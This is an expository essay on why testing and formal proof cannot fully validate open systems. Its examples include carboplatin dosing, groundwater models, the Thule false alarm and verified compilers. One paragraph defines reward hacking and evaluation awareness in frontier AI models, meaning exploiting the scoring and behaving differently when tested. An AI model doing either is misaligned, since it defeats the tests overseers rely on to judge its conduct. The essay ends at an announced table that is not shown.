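# Limits on validating complex open systems before deployment

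## What verification, validation and open systems mean

Engineers test a system before people rely on it by running it on chosen inputs, comparing the results with the expected ones, and repairing the faults they find. This catches so many faults that nobody seriously proposes doing without it. But computer scientists have argued since at least the 1960s about how much confidence to place in a system that passes its tests. The question is hardest for a system whose surroundings its makers can neither fully describe nor control, such as a program in a busy hospital or an AI model that anyone may talk to.

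*Verification* is checking that a system meets its written specification. *Validation* is checking that it does what people need in the conditions where they will use it. The distinction matters because a system can pass one check and fail the other. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the software in medical devices, makes nearly the same distinction in its guidance *General Principles of Software Validation*. It describes verification as evidence that the output of each phase of development meets the requirements for that phase. Validation must also confirm that the specifications themselves "conform to user needs and intended uses". The FDA notes that many textbooks use the two words interchangeably.

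### A dose calculator with no faults in its code

Carboplatin is a chemotherapy drug that leaves the body mostly through the kidneys, so the right dose depends on how well a patient's kidneys work. Doctors commonly set the dose with a formula that the pharmacologist Calvert and his colleagues published in 1989. Caires, Costalonga and Costa e Silva (2026), in *Prevention and Management of Carboplatin Nephrotoxicity*, give it as:

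dose (mg) = target exposure × (GFR + 25)

GFR, the glomerular filtration rate, is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres. The 25 accounts for the drug that leaves the body by other routes. The target exposure, often 5 or 6, is how much drug the blood should carry over time. Calvert's team measured GFR directly, with a tracer, in 31 patients. Many hospitals cannot easily do that, so they estimate GFR from creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood.

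Suppose a hospital wants a program to do this calculation. The specification lists four inputs (age, sex, weight and blood creatinine), an equation for estimating GFR from them, and Calvert's formula for calculating the dose. If the programmers make no mistakes, the program will return exactly the dose the specification requires for every permitted input, and so it will pass verification.

A patient who has lost both legs has less muscle and so makes less creatinine, which can make their kidneys look healthier than they are. If the patient's true GFR is 60 but the estimate is 100, then for a target exposure of 5 the program prints a dose of 625 mg, almost 50% more than the 5 × 85 = 425 mg the patient needs. The code follows the specification correctly, but the specification has no rule for such patients, so no test derived from it can reveal the fault. Only validation could catch it, and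 only if somebody thought of amputees or happened to meet one. Caires and colleagues recommend measuring GFR directly in patients with amputations, paraplegia or severe muscle loss, for whom estimates may be unreliable.

The imaginary hospital resembles real ones. The same review describes a 2017 study of 2,471 English patients in which Cockcroft–Gault, a widely used estimating equation, produced a dose that was off by more than 20% for over a quarter of them. In a study of 292 patients in Massachusetts, those for whom Cockcroft–Gault produced a dose more than 15% higher than a better equation did died within 90 days at about three times the rate of the others. The confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.65, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

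*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay for programmers, argues that nobody proves a program is correct, only that it conforms to a specification. The specification may be incomplete, as the hospital's was, or it may rest on an assumption that fails in practice, such as that no other program is writing to the same file.

With a one-line formula, an investigator can find out fairly quickly whether the code or the specification caused an overdose. This is harder with large scientific simulations. Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, discusses the difficulty, which philosophers call the Duhem problem. When a simulation disagrees with the world, scientists cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the programmers made an error or the underlying model was a poor description. He thinks they can mostly separate the two causes if they verify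 the component models first, leave them unchanged during validation, and simulate the same thing with two or more models. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that someone can verify the components separately.

### Closed and open systems

A *closed system* is one whose makers can list or control everything that affects its behaviour. The dose calculator's arithmetic is nearly closed, because it takes four numbers, each within a fixed range, and returns one. The behaviour of an *open system* depends on inputs and surroundings that nobody can fully list or control in advance. The calculator becomes part of an open system once it is used on a ward, where a nurse may type a weight in pounds instead of kilograms and the creatinine figure comes from a laboratory outside the programmers' control.

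According to *Clinical questions and good practice statements of clinical practice guidelines*, a guideline on kidney injury during cancer treatment, US laboratories had moved by the end of 2010 to a more accurate way of measuring creatinine, which lowered readings by about 0.2 mg/dL. The lower readings made patients' kidneys look healthier although they had not changed, so the old formula began to give doses that were too high. The FDA responded by capping the GFR that doctors may enter at 125, which limits the dose to 600, 750 or 900 mg for target exposures of 4, 5 and 6. A calculator that a hospital had properly validated in 2005 could therefore have become dangerous by 2011 even though its code was the same. Cases like this are part of the reason some philosophers hold that nobody can fully validate an open system.

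### The vocabulary of testing

*Deployment* means putting a system to real use, whether inside the developer's own organisation (*internal deployment*) or outside it (*release*). The calculator is deployed when a pharmacist first prepares a real dose from its output. Developers usually keep changing software after deployment, and those changes can introduce defects. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of these, the defect came from a change made after the product's initial production and distribution. A cautious hospital might choose a *staged release*, giving the program to one ward first and widening access only while monitoring finds no serious fault.

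The *operational profile* is the distribution of inputs and situations that a system meets in use. For hospital software, it includes how many patients are over eighty, how many have lost a limb, and how often someone mistypes a weight. Two hospitals running identical software can have quite different profiles. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described the profile as a quantitative account of how people will use a system, and proposed that developers direct their effort accordingly. Rare cases then get little attention. If one patient in 500 is an amputee, a random sample of 100 test patients will include none about four times in five. FDA guidance partly addresses this by letting testers build profiles of hazardous or malicious use as well as expected use.

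Testing also requires a way to decide whether each result is right, called a *test oracle*. It may be an expected answer, a rule, a person or a grading model. The hospital's oracle might be a pharmacist who works out each dose by hand. If she uses the same estimating equation as the program, she will also get 625 mg, and the test will pass. A direct measurement of the patient's GFR would be a much better oracle, but more expensive.

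The *test framework* consists of the tasks, software, oracle and environment that together run and score the tests. Engineers often call the running software alone the *harness*. Here the framework would include the list of sample patients, the script that feeds them to the calculator, the pharmacist's answers and a copy of the hospital database. A script that supplies creatinine in the wrong units will spoil the results however good the calculator is, so the FDA wants testing tools to be at least as good as the software they help to develop.

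All this effort should produce *assurance*, meaning justified confidence, based on stated evidence, that a system has a required property. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers the software that device makers use in their own factories and quality systems. It treats assurance as confidence that software is fit for its intended use, and repeats the agency's older view that testing alone is often insufficient. Developers may set out their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The hospital's safety case might combine the test results with a rule that a doctor measures GFR directly in every amputee.

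### Why nobody can test every case

For a closed system, at least, it can seem that patience would be enough. Just try every input.

A program whose only inputs are two 64-bit integers, a standard size on current computers, has 2^128 possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly 10^22 years, nearly 800 billion times the age of the universe. A million machines working in parallel would still need about 10^16 years.

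The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same calculation for a real machine. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could know that a circuit in his university's computer multiplied two 27-bit integers correctly. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. At a billion tests a second, it would now take about seven months. His argument still holds, though, because every extra bit doubles the work, and going from 27-bit to 64-bit numbers multiplies it by 2^74.

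Dijkstra also observed that the multiplier will perform only a negligible fraction of all possible multiplications in its working life, yet its users must insist that it can do every one correctly, because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. Testers can also sample only a negligible fraction, and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

Dijkstra's much-repeated remark that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence" first appears in two texts that he dated August 1969. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, whose second edition came out in April 1970, it is a corollary at the end of the section on the reliability of mechanisms. The same sentence occurs in a shorter working paper, *Structured programming*, in which he concludes that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

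Taken literally, the remark is a little too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists some exceptions. If a function accepts only a single byte, there are 256 possible inputs, and testing all of them shows whether the function is correct. Testers can also sort inputs into classes, prove that a program which is right for one member of a class is right for every member, and then test one of each. But most of the assurance then comes from the proof. Testers who assume without proof that all sixty-year-olds of a given weight and creatinine level belong in one class will wrongly include the amputee.

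The more components a program has, the less likely it is to be correct. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components has probability p of being correct, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. For a program with a thousand components, that is about 37% if each component is 99.9% likely to be correct, and about one in 23,000 if each is 99% likely to be correct.

His remedy was for programmers to structure their programs so that a person can reason about them and argue from the parts to the correctness of the whole, rather than treat the program as a black box. Proof has limits of its own, since no general method can decide every question about every program, but for software that people write by hand, the advice at least gives them a structure to examine.

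### Programs that nobody wrote line by line

Verification helps much less with a learned model. In machine learning, developers write a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. These numbers determine what the model does. The developers can inspect every one of them, but no programmer chose any of them for a reason that a reviewer could check, and there is no line-by-line specification to compare them with. The FDA asks for specifications with a measurable or objectively verifiable level of detail. For a model that answers any question a person may type, developers have at best a general description of good conduct and a great many examples. They can still verify the training code, but they have to use validation to check nearly everything people care about.

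Even simple learned models show the difficulty. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has a narrow safe range, and the daily dose patients need varies from 0.5 mg to 60 mg. Researchers have therefore fitted dosing algorithms to patients' records and genetic data. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* (Asiimwe and Pirmohamed, 2022) describes a trial of one such algorithm, built from a mostly White population. African American patients whose doctors followed it spent 35.2% of their time in the safe range, compared with 43.5% for those whose doctors used only clinical information. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose*, a later study of patients in Latin America and US Latinos, attributes the worse result to overdosing, which occurred because the trial had not tested for gene variants common in people of African ancestry.

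This case resembles the amputee's, except that the gap was in the data rather than the specification. *Warfarin dosing algorithms*, a review of 433 algorithms, found that only 28% of the development datasets had at least 5% Black patients, and the median share in those datasets was 14%. The hospital could fix its calculator by adding a rule to the specification, but the developers of a learned model usually have to collect more data, retrain the model and repeat the tests, because retraining may have changed its behaviour for everyone else.

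*Frontier models*, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, bring two complications that a dose calculator does not. One is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. The other is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This may change how the model behaves, whereas the calculator shows 625 mg whether a tester or a pharmacist is using it.

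### Three questions about "enough" testing

When people ask whether someone tested a system enough, they may want to know what anyone could learn about it in principle, given unlimited time and money. The sum with 2^128 cases and the limits of proof both concern this question. Or they may want to know what the tests actually show. If the program's results for a thousand ordinary patients match the formula when checked by hand, that is good evidence that the program follows the formula for ordinary patients. It is no evidence about amputees, and little evidence about whether the formula suits the patients.

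Or they may be asking how much testing the developer chose to pay for. When a company stops after a week because a competitor is about to launch, the limit is commercial rather than mathematical. The company could have tested for longer, and its engineers may have known which tests they were leaving out. Every developer has to stop at some point, since, as the FDA puts it, "a developer cannot test forever". The agency's answer is to match the effort to the harm a failure could do. Musa assumed that a schedule might cut testing short, and wanted developers to test the most-used functions most heavily so that at least those would be reliable when time ran out.

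## Why passing tests cannot fully validate an open system

The best-known argument that nobody can fully test an open system came from groundwater modeling. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the US government was considering burying high-level nuclear waste inside Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. A full trial would have taken thousands of years, so engineers relied on computer models of how water and radioactive material move through rock. Many reported that they had "verified" or "validated" these models.

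Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. Verifying a model, in their sense, means showing that it is true, which is much stronger than showing that a program meets its specification. They also criticized the US Department of Energy's definition of validation, under which a validated model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

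### The argument about groundwater models

Oreskes and colleagues hold that people can establish the truth of an if-then statement only in a closed system. Mathematics and formal logic are closed, but very few other systems are. Suppose a writer says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and revise her paper. It rains, but a friend visits and finds that she isn't there. The friend decides that her statement was false, then learns that her mother has died. The statement was incomplete rather than false, because it left out everything that might interfere.

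To model groundwater, modellers divide the rock into blocks that may be metres or kilometres across, and give each block a single conductivity (how easily water passes through it) and a single porosity (how much of it is empty space). They usually measure these properties on a much smaller scale, at a limited number of places, and have to assume the rest. More drilling helps only up to a point, because closely spaced holes may change how water flows through the rock, and knowing every value would require mining out the whole region.

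Even if the model matches the water level in every well, other models would match too. In a simple model of steady flow between two rivers, the water levels between them depend on the rate at which rain soaks in divided by the conductivity. Doubling both numbers leaves every level unchanged but doubles the speed of the water, so pollution reaches the river in half the time. An engineer cannot tell from the well levels alone which version is right. Scientists call this *non-uniqueness*, and philosophers call it underdetermination. It also occurs outside computer modeling. Early supporters of continental drift pointed to the related animals of Africa and South America, but their opponents could explain these equally well with land bridges. Errors can also cancel out, so two wrong assumptions can produce a right answer without anyone noticing.

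On another day the friend finds the writer at home, hard at work, and concludes that it must be raining. But it may be a beautiful day and the paper may simply be important to her. Logicians call this mistake *affirming the consequent*:

if p, then q; q; therefore p.

A modeller makes the same mistake if she reasons that her model must be true because it matches the well data, as a true model would. A model can make a successful prediction and still be wrong in some respect, although a failed prediction does show that there is an error somewhere.

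Modellers usually calibrate a model by adjusting its inputs until the output fits the observed data. Some hydrologists hold back part of the data as a test. But the calibrated model almost always fits the held-back data poorly, so they adjust it again, and that data becomes part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". A programmer who keeps patching a program until it passes a fixed set of tests does much the same thing.

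They also cite a review of five studies that compared models' forecasts with what later happened. None of the forecasts was accurate, in several cases because the modellers had calibrated the models on records too short to show the range of natural conditions. Five studies are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the logical argument does not depend on one.

### Confirmation comes in degrees

On this view, a successful test *confirms* a hypothesis, meaning that it makes the hypothesis more probable without proving it. The probability rises as successes become more numerous and varied.

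Passing a varied set of tests is stronger evidence that a system is sound when those tests catch faults that a narrower set would miss. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its new dose calculator has a serious fault. A sound calculator would pass a test on one ordinary patient, but so would 90% of faulty ones. After a pass, the probability that the calculator is sound is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 53%. If the test also includes amputees and only 10% of faulty calculators would pass it, a pass raises the probability to about 91%. Repeating the test on the same ordinary patient adds nothing, because a faulty program that passed once will pass every time.

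Some engineers working on Yucca Mountain had argued that testing a model in conditions that do not matter to the regulator wastes resources and leads people to reject models that are good enough. Oreskes and colleagues accept that this sometimes happens but still want varied tests, because success in several settings supports the model's basic picture and failure helps show where the model stops working. They would also replace "validated" with graded words such as "good", "fair" and "poor", which encourage people to ask for details.

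Oreskes's later essay *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science* argues that scientists have learned to predict well for systems that are simple or that repeat themselves. Eclipses involve few variables and recur often. Weather is chaotic, but the US National Weather Service issues 10 million forecasts a year, and forecasters have repeatedly corrected their models after errors. Models of forest growth, or of pollutants moving through rock, have had no such correction. If reliability comes from a long record of corrected failures, nobody can show that a new model is reliable before people use it.

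Her claim is about history rather than logic, and it seems right for a system that is unlike its predecessors. New bridges are an obvious objection, since they usually stand up, but engineers have built a great many bridges and mostly build the next one like the last.

Oreskes thinks that trying to close the gap by putting more of the world into the model can backfire, a difficulty she calls the "complexity paradox". Each new factor makes the model more realistic, but somebody has to measure it, represent it and work out how it interacts with everything else. She cites a 1973 analysis of ecological models in which adding variables reduced the systematic bias but increased the uncertainty, because the measurement errors accumulated. If a prediction is the sum of k quantities, each with an independent error of typical size s, the typical error of the total is s√k, so a hundred quantities give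 ten times the error of one. The extra detail may still be worth having because it reduces bias, but people may trust a more detailed model more even though its predictions are less certain.

### Fitness for a stated purpose

Ptolemy's earth-centred model of the heavens predicted the positions of the planets better than Copernicus's did until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits. Oreskes uses this to warn that false models can make true predictions. But the example also supports the opposing view, since somebody who only wanted to know where Mars would be next month would have done well to use Ptolemy's model.

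Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, defends validation in this practical sense. A model is valid if it performs well enough for its intended use, and anyone who claims that it does must state the purpose, the criteria and the context. For example, a model of the vegetation on Mount Saint Helens might assume that the volcano does not erupt. Ecologists can validate it for quiet years, and it remains valid for those years even though it will not apply after an eruption. If the context changes, they must validate the model again, and each success in a new context widens the domain in which they may use it.

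He thinks critics have confused validation with certainty. "Confirm" and "validate" are synonyms in the dictionary, so replacing one with the other achieves little. A criterion that no model could meet is also not a fair test. He suggests, as a first proposal for ecology, that a model's outputs for the most important variables should fall within the 95% confidence interval 75% of the time. Those numbers are debatable, but a model could fail this test.

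Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* considers models that nobody took to be true. It describes two attempts to explain why the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe were patchy. In the Wissel model, the forest is a grid of squares that pass through four stages, from open ground to mature beech. When an old beech falls, sunlight reaches the trunk of its neighbour to the north and may kill it. This rule is enough to turn a random grid patchy. The BEFORE model adds four height layers and storms that topple the tallest trees.

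BEFORE represents a forest as a grid, although no real forest is one. Its makers still counted it as validated because it produced both the patches and the local cycles of growth, neither of which they had written into the rules. On Weisberg's account, scientists who validate a model are confirming a hypothesis about how it resembles the world, and their research goals help determine which resemblances matter.

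This removes the demand that the whole model be true, but the claim that it resembles the world is still a hypothesis, which evidence confirms only by degrees. Both forest models produce patches from different ingredients, so the patches alone do not show which ingredients matter in a real forest. Weisberg treats the reliability of a model's predictions as a separate question, and it is usually the important one for somebody about to depend on a system.

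Nordstrom (2012), in *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*, reviews the dispute and argues firmly against the word "validation". He grants that it is common in engineering and seems useful in law, but he thinks it misleads when scientists apply it to models. One geochemical model worked well for calculating whether the water in a shallow limestone aquifer in Pennsylvania was saturated with calcite, but it may not work at all elsewhere. He argues that if scientists have to validate a model again at every site, they do not really mean validation. This is not very convincing, because something can be valid and still need renewal, as a passport does.

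Nordstrom's point about incentives is stronger. Nuclear waste agencies paid consultants to validate models, and a consultant with a large contract was unlikely to report that the job was impossible. The official definitions of validation did little to prevent this, because they required a "good" or "adequate" representation without specifying who decides. According to Nordstrom, participants at a 1994 Department of Energy meeting in Denver agreed to avoid the word "validation", and most often replaced it with "confidence-building". Many of them still thought that scientists could partially validate small laboratory models, but not a model of the entire repository. The US National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) uses "evaluation" and notes that some of the older terms suggest a single act of approval.

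Modellers' choice of words can have consequences. In spring 1997 the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota, would crest at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and at 49 feet if some did. It warned that these figures were uncertain, but according to Oreskes, local officials treated them as facts, and the town prepared for 51 feet. The river reached 54.11 feet and caused $1–2 billion in damage. Rykiel would rather educate the audience than change the vocabulary, but he agrees with Oreskes that modellers should give the public measures of performance instead of simply declaring a model valid.

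They differ more over context. Rykiel says that the context includes all the unstated assumptions, and admits that nobody can feasibly list them for a complex model. Users therefore cannot always know when the context has changed. For example, a hospital whose dose calculator became unsafe after the change in creatinine measurement would have had no reason to suspect the software. Oreskes and colleagues consider a proposal to validate each model only for a particular process, site or range of conditions. They reply that even then more than one version of the model fits the data, and somebody still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

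A validation in Rykiel's sense describes how a system performed under certain conditions. Using it to forecast performance requires assuming that the conditions of use will be similar in every way that matters, and none of the original tests can establish that.

### Finding the fault after a failed test

When Copernicus proposed that the earth goes round the sun, astronomers realised that the stars should appear to shift between summer and winter. They looked and saw no shift, and many rejected the theory. The earth does move, but they had wrongly assumed that the stars were close enough for their instruments to detect the shift.

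The case Oreskes describes shows that the Duhem problem also arises outside simulations. Every test checks a theory together with its background assumptions and the instruments used. Rykiel mentions a smaller example from ecology, in which users reanalysed a model for two months before discovering that they had misread the data. A passed test is just as ambiguous as a failed one, because the model may have matched the data for the wrong reasons, but people seldom investigate a pass as thoroughly.

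When a computer simulation fails a test, the error may be in the code. The philosopher Eric Winsberg describes how climate modellers turn their equations into a program, compare its output with data, and, if the match is poor, change either the equations or the way the program approximates them. They repeat this until the match is good, and by then nobody can say whether the data support the equations or the approximation. Pronskikh proposes leaving verified components unchanged during validation. In his example, a team simulating a thunderstorm adjusts its cloud model to fit that storm, and the model then does worse on others. He concedes that modellers cannot always keep verification and validation separate.

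He also recommends comparing independent models, but these can share a mistake. In his own example, MAD and Synergia, two programs that physicists use to simulate particle accelerators, differ in their high-level assumptions but share the same underlying electrodynamics. If the electrodynamics were wrong, the programs could agree and both be mistaken. Nobody seriously doubts the electrodynamics, but two teams of programmers who share a false belief about patients will also write programs that agree.

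### How far the argument applies to software

As in the groundwater case, nobody can prove by collecting successes that a program will do what people need wherever they use it, because that claim is a generalisation about the world. The program itself is different. A program that controls a pump does not describe anything, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is true. Software developers also have large advantages over geologists. They built the mechanism and do not have to infer it. They can often repeat a failure with the same inputs, change one part at a time and read the code, so they can usually work out what went wrong.

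Non-uniqueness also carries over for anyone who relies on tests alone. Suppose a program should compute f(x), and testers try it at the points x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Now consider

g(x) = f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ).

For any value of c, g gives the right answer on every test, but unless c is zero, it gives a wrong answer on every other input. With ordinary code, a programmer can read the source and see that it does not compute g. Developers cannot yet do this reliably for a large learned model, so in this respect they are closer to the hydrologist. In 1994, Oreskes and colleagues remarked in passing that their conclusion no doubt held for many artificial intelligence models.

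Knowing a system's code completely would still not be enough to validate it. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with an incident from October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted it because the system was new, tensions were fairly low, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth, which the designers had not foreseen.

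Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, argues that every program depends on a model of its surroundings, and that every model leaves things out. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program agrees with its model, but there is no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. Testing in a simulation doesn't solve this problem, because the simulation is also based on a model. If the designers at Thule had tested their program against a simulated sky, they would presumably have left the moon out of the simulation too.

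He illustrates the difficulty with a refrigerator. A buyer might specify that it must stay between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius and use no more than 200 watts. A refrigerator could meet this specification even if it threw projectiles across the kitchen whenever someone opened the door, while a good one would fail if its owner ran a toaster inside. The buyer therefore has to describe proper use as well as the machine, and there is no natural point at which that description is complete.

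Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification*, thinks Smith claims too much. If we could know the world only through models, he argues, we could never tell whether a model resembled it, so we must sometimes be able to describe the world directly. Some requirements are also purely mathematical, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, and for these a proof can cover everything except a hardware fault. Where people are involved, designers can specify what the system will do if the operator takes a given action.

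These are good objections to the claim that no system can ever be proved correct, but they do not help much with Thule. A conditional specification moves the uncertainty into its condition, and Ladkin agrees that it may be hard to guarantee that the condition holds. The designers could have specified that the alarm would be accurate if nothing but missiles returned such signals. They might then have proved that the program met this specification, but the alarm would still have gone off at moonrise.

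A more practical response is to make the system less open by restricting its inputs and users. A dosing program can reject a patient weight of 900 kg, and a hospital can allow only trained pharmacists to use the program. The FDA similarly capped the kidney function that doctors may enter into the carboplatin formula. Such restrictions make the conditions of use more like the conditions of testing, although hydrologists cannot impose them on the natural systems they model.

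But they work only against dangers that somebody has foreseen, and they depend on people respecting them and on the pharmacist not being off sick. In another false alarm that Smith describes, an operator had loaded a training tape simulating a Soviet attack onto a spare computer, which then happened to take over from the main one. Removing people from the system would prevent mistakes like this, but at Thule it was people who realised that the attack was not real. Smith concludes, much as Oreskes does about prediction, that people accept most programs because they have worked fairly well in their intended setting for a long time. A system to defend against a nuclear attack can never have that kind of trial.

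Developers cannot show in advance that an open system will do what people need in every situation it will meet, because they cannot list all the situations, and a system that succeeds in the ones they tested may still fail in the rest. More money and time would make the list longer but would not complete it. Developers can fully validate an open system only in a narrower sense, by showing that it has met every criterion they set, for a stated purpose and under stated conditions. Engineers could have fully validated the Thule station in that sense before they switched it on, and the moon would still have set off the alarm.

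## What formal proof can settle and what it leaves open

The engineers at Thule could not have tested their program on every pattern of radar signals, but they might have proved that it followed its specification for all of them. They would have needed to write both the specification and a model of the machine, defining what each instruction does, in mathematical notation. A proof is a chain of small logical steps showing that the program, run on the modeled machine, meets the specification. Such chains are long, so researchers usually use another program, a *proof checker*, to confirm that every step follows the rules.

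### A proof about every input

This program multiplies two whole numbers, a and b, neither of them negative, by repeated addition:

```
r = 0
n = b
while n > 0:
    r = r + a
    n = n - 1
```

The specification is that the program stops with r = a × b. To prove this, we look for an equation that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop:

r + a × n = a × b

The equation r + a × n = a × b holds at the start, when r is 0 and n is b. Each pass adds a to r and takes 1 from n, so the left side becomes (r + a) + a × (n − 1), which equals its previous value. The loop must end, because n is a whole number that falls by 1 each time. When it ends, n is 0, so the equation reduces to r = a × b.

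This short argument covers every pair of numbers, so it also rules out a program that is right only on the tested pairs. In a 1989 draft, *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, the computer scientist John McCarthy credits Alan Turing and John von Neumann with early proofs of this kind.

The proof assumes that r can grow without limit. On a machine whose 64-bit numbers wrap round to zero when they get too large, the program multiplies 2^32 by 2^32 and returns 0. The proof is still valid, but its model of the machine is wrong. A programmer can repair the proof by adding the condition that a × b is less than 2^64, and whoever uses the program must then ensure that the condition holds.

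### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can take an arbitrary program, always finish, and always answer correctly whether what the program computes has a given property. The result applies to any such property that some programs have and others lack, but not to properties of how a program's text looks.

Suppose there were such a procedure for the property "returns the product of its inputs". Take any program Q, and write a new program that first runs Q, throws away the result, and then multiplies its own inputs correctly. The new program has the property if and only if Q eventually stops. We could therefore use the procedure to determine whether any given program stops. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

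The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. Programmers can still prove interesting things about particular programs, such as the multiplication program. They can also write programs with a proof in mind, or use a tool that sometimes returns "don't know".

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat itself forever. In principle, running it for long enough would settle any such question about it. But even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, far too many to run through in practice.

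A language model that accepts a limited amount of text is finite too. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^5000 prompts of a thousand fragments each. The number of prompts to check and the lack of a mathematical definition of harm prevent anyone from proving that such a model never gives harmful advice. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle here, because the model is finite.

### The dispute over proofs and machines

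De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification would fail for largely human reasons. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it and use it. Even then they make mistakes. They accepted Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that nobody would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They thought fully automatic verifiers were "out of the question", and pointed out that nobody had yet verified a working system.

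That prediction now looks wrong. Researchers have since produced machine-checked proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, and for most of CompCert, a compiler that translates the programming language C into machine instructions. According to McCarthy, people in the field had expected from the beginning that the proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand, so they wanted computers to check them.

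Another of their objections has held up much better. The requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other cannot be a formal proof. That step can be large for a realistic program. They note that the French national railway's payroll involved more than 3,000 pay rates. A developer of statistical software made a similar point in *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He could not recall a case in ten years in which a proof of correctness would have been useful, and he distinguished bugs in the code from errors in the specification.

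The philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument against verification in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause events in physical machines. He wrote that complete reliability through verification was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten computer scientists replied in *Editorial Process Verification* that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since nobody in their field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered that Dijkstra and Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had made that claim. Hoare had written in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text.

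In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise quoted Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment", and a reader complained. Barwise replied that restoring the words would not solve the problem, because "environment" could mean either the machine's real surroundings or a mathematical model of them. A proof is about the model. The same is true of a calculation of a satellite's orbit, and such calculations are still useful. We learn from experience whether a model fits, and models of computers usually fit well because people designed the computers.

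A formal proof about a program covers only *program correctness*. Barwise distinguished this from *computer system correctness*, which means that the machine carries out the intended task in the world. Proving system correctness would require a model of the users and everything else around the machine. He thought modeling the solar system was "a piece of cake" by comparison.

McCarthy made much the same distinction using the example of a program that directs aircraft landings. Its designers can prove that it never clears a plane to land until it has recorded the previous one leaving the runway. To prove that the planes land safely, they would also need a theory of how pilots, radios and aircraft behave.

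Fetzer was right that deduction alone cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do, but it does not follow that verification is impossible, as he also claimed. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes this stronger claim by noting that any real program can be proved in one step to meet a specification that everything satisfies. The refutation works, but it also shows that people learn little from hearing that a program is "verified" if they have not read the specification.

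Paulson (2025) says in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing completely. Some people came close to that view. McCarthy's draft describes the goal as eliminating the testing of programs on cases, although it also lists five ways a verified program might fail, including a faulty machine, a faulty compiler and a specification that does not describe what the customer wanted.

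### Where the faults in verified software were

How much these gaps matter in practice is an empirical question, and two teams have looked for faults in verified software.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Yang, Chen and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong, so they did not need to know the right answer in advance. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used.

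CompCert was one of the 11 compilers tested. The team found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in its front end, which the proof did not then cover. One of them made it get the comparison −1 ≤ 1 wrong in one context. Two more faults came from the proof's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, a separate program, caught the bad instructions. The middle part of a compiler rearranges code to make it faster. The team found bugs in this part of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's after about six years of processor time.

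This is strong evidence for the proof, but only for the kinds of program that Csmith generates, which at the time contained no floating-point numbers or text strings. Regehr, a member of the team, later wrote that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. In a distributed system, several computers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol that keeps the copies consistent even when machines crash. The team found 16 bugs by reading the code and using a tool that duplicated and reordered messages and made disk operations fail.

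The table gives the layer of each fault. The counts come from Fonseca and colleagues, except those for CompCert, which come from Yang and colleagues. The table leaves out a few CompCert crashes.

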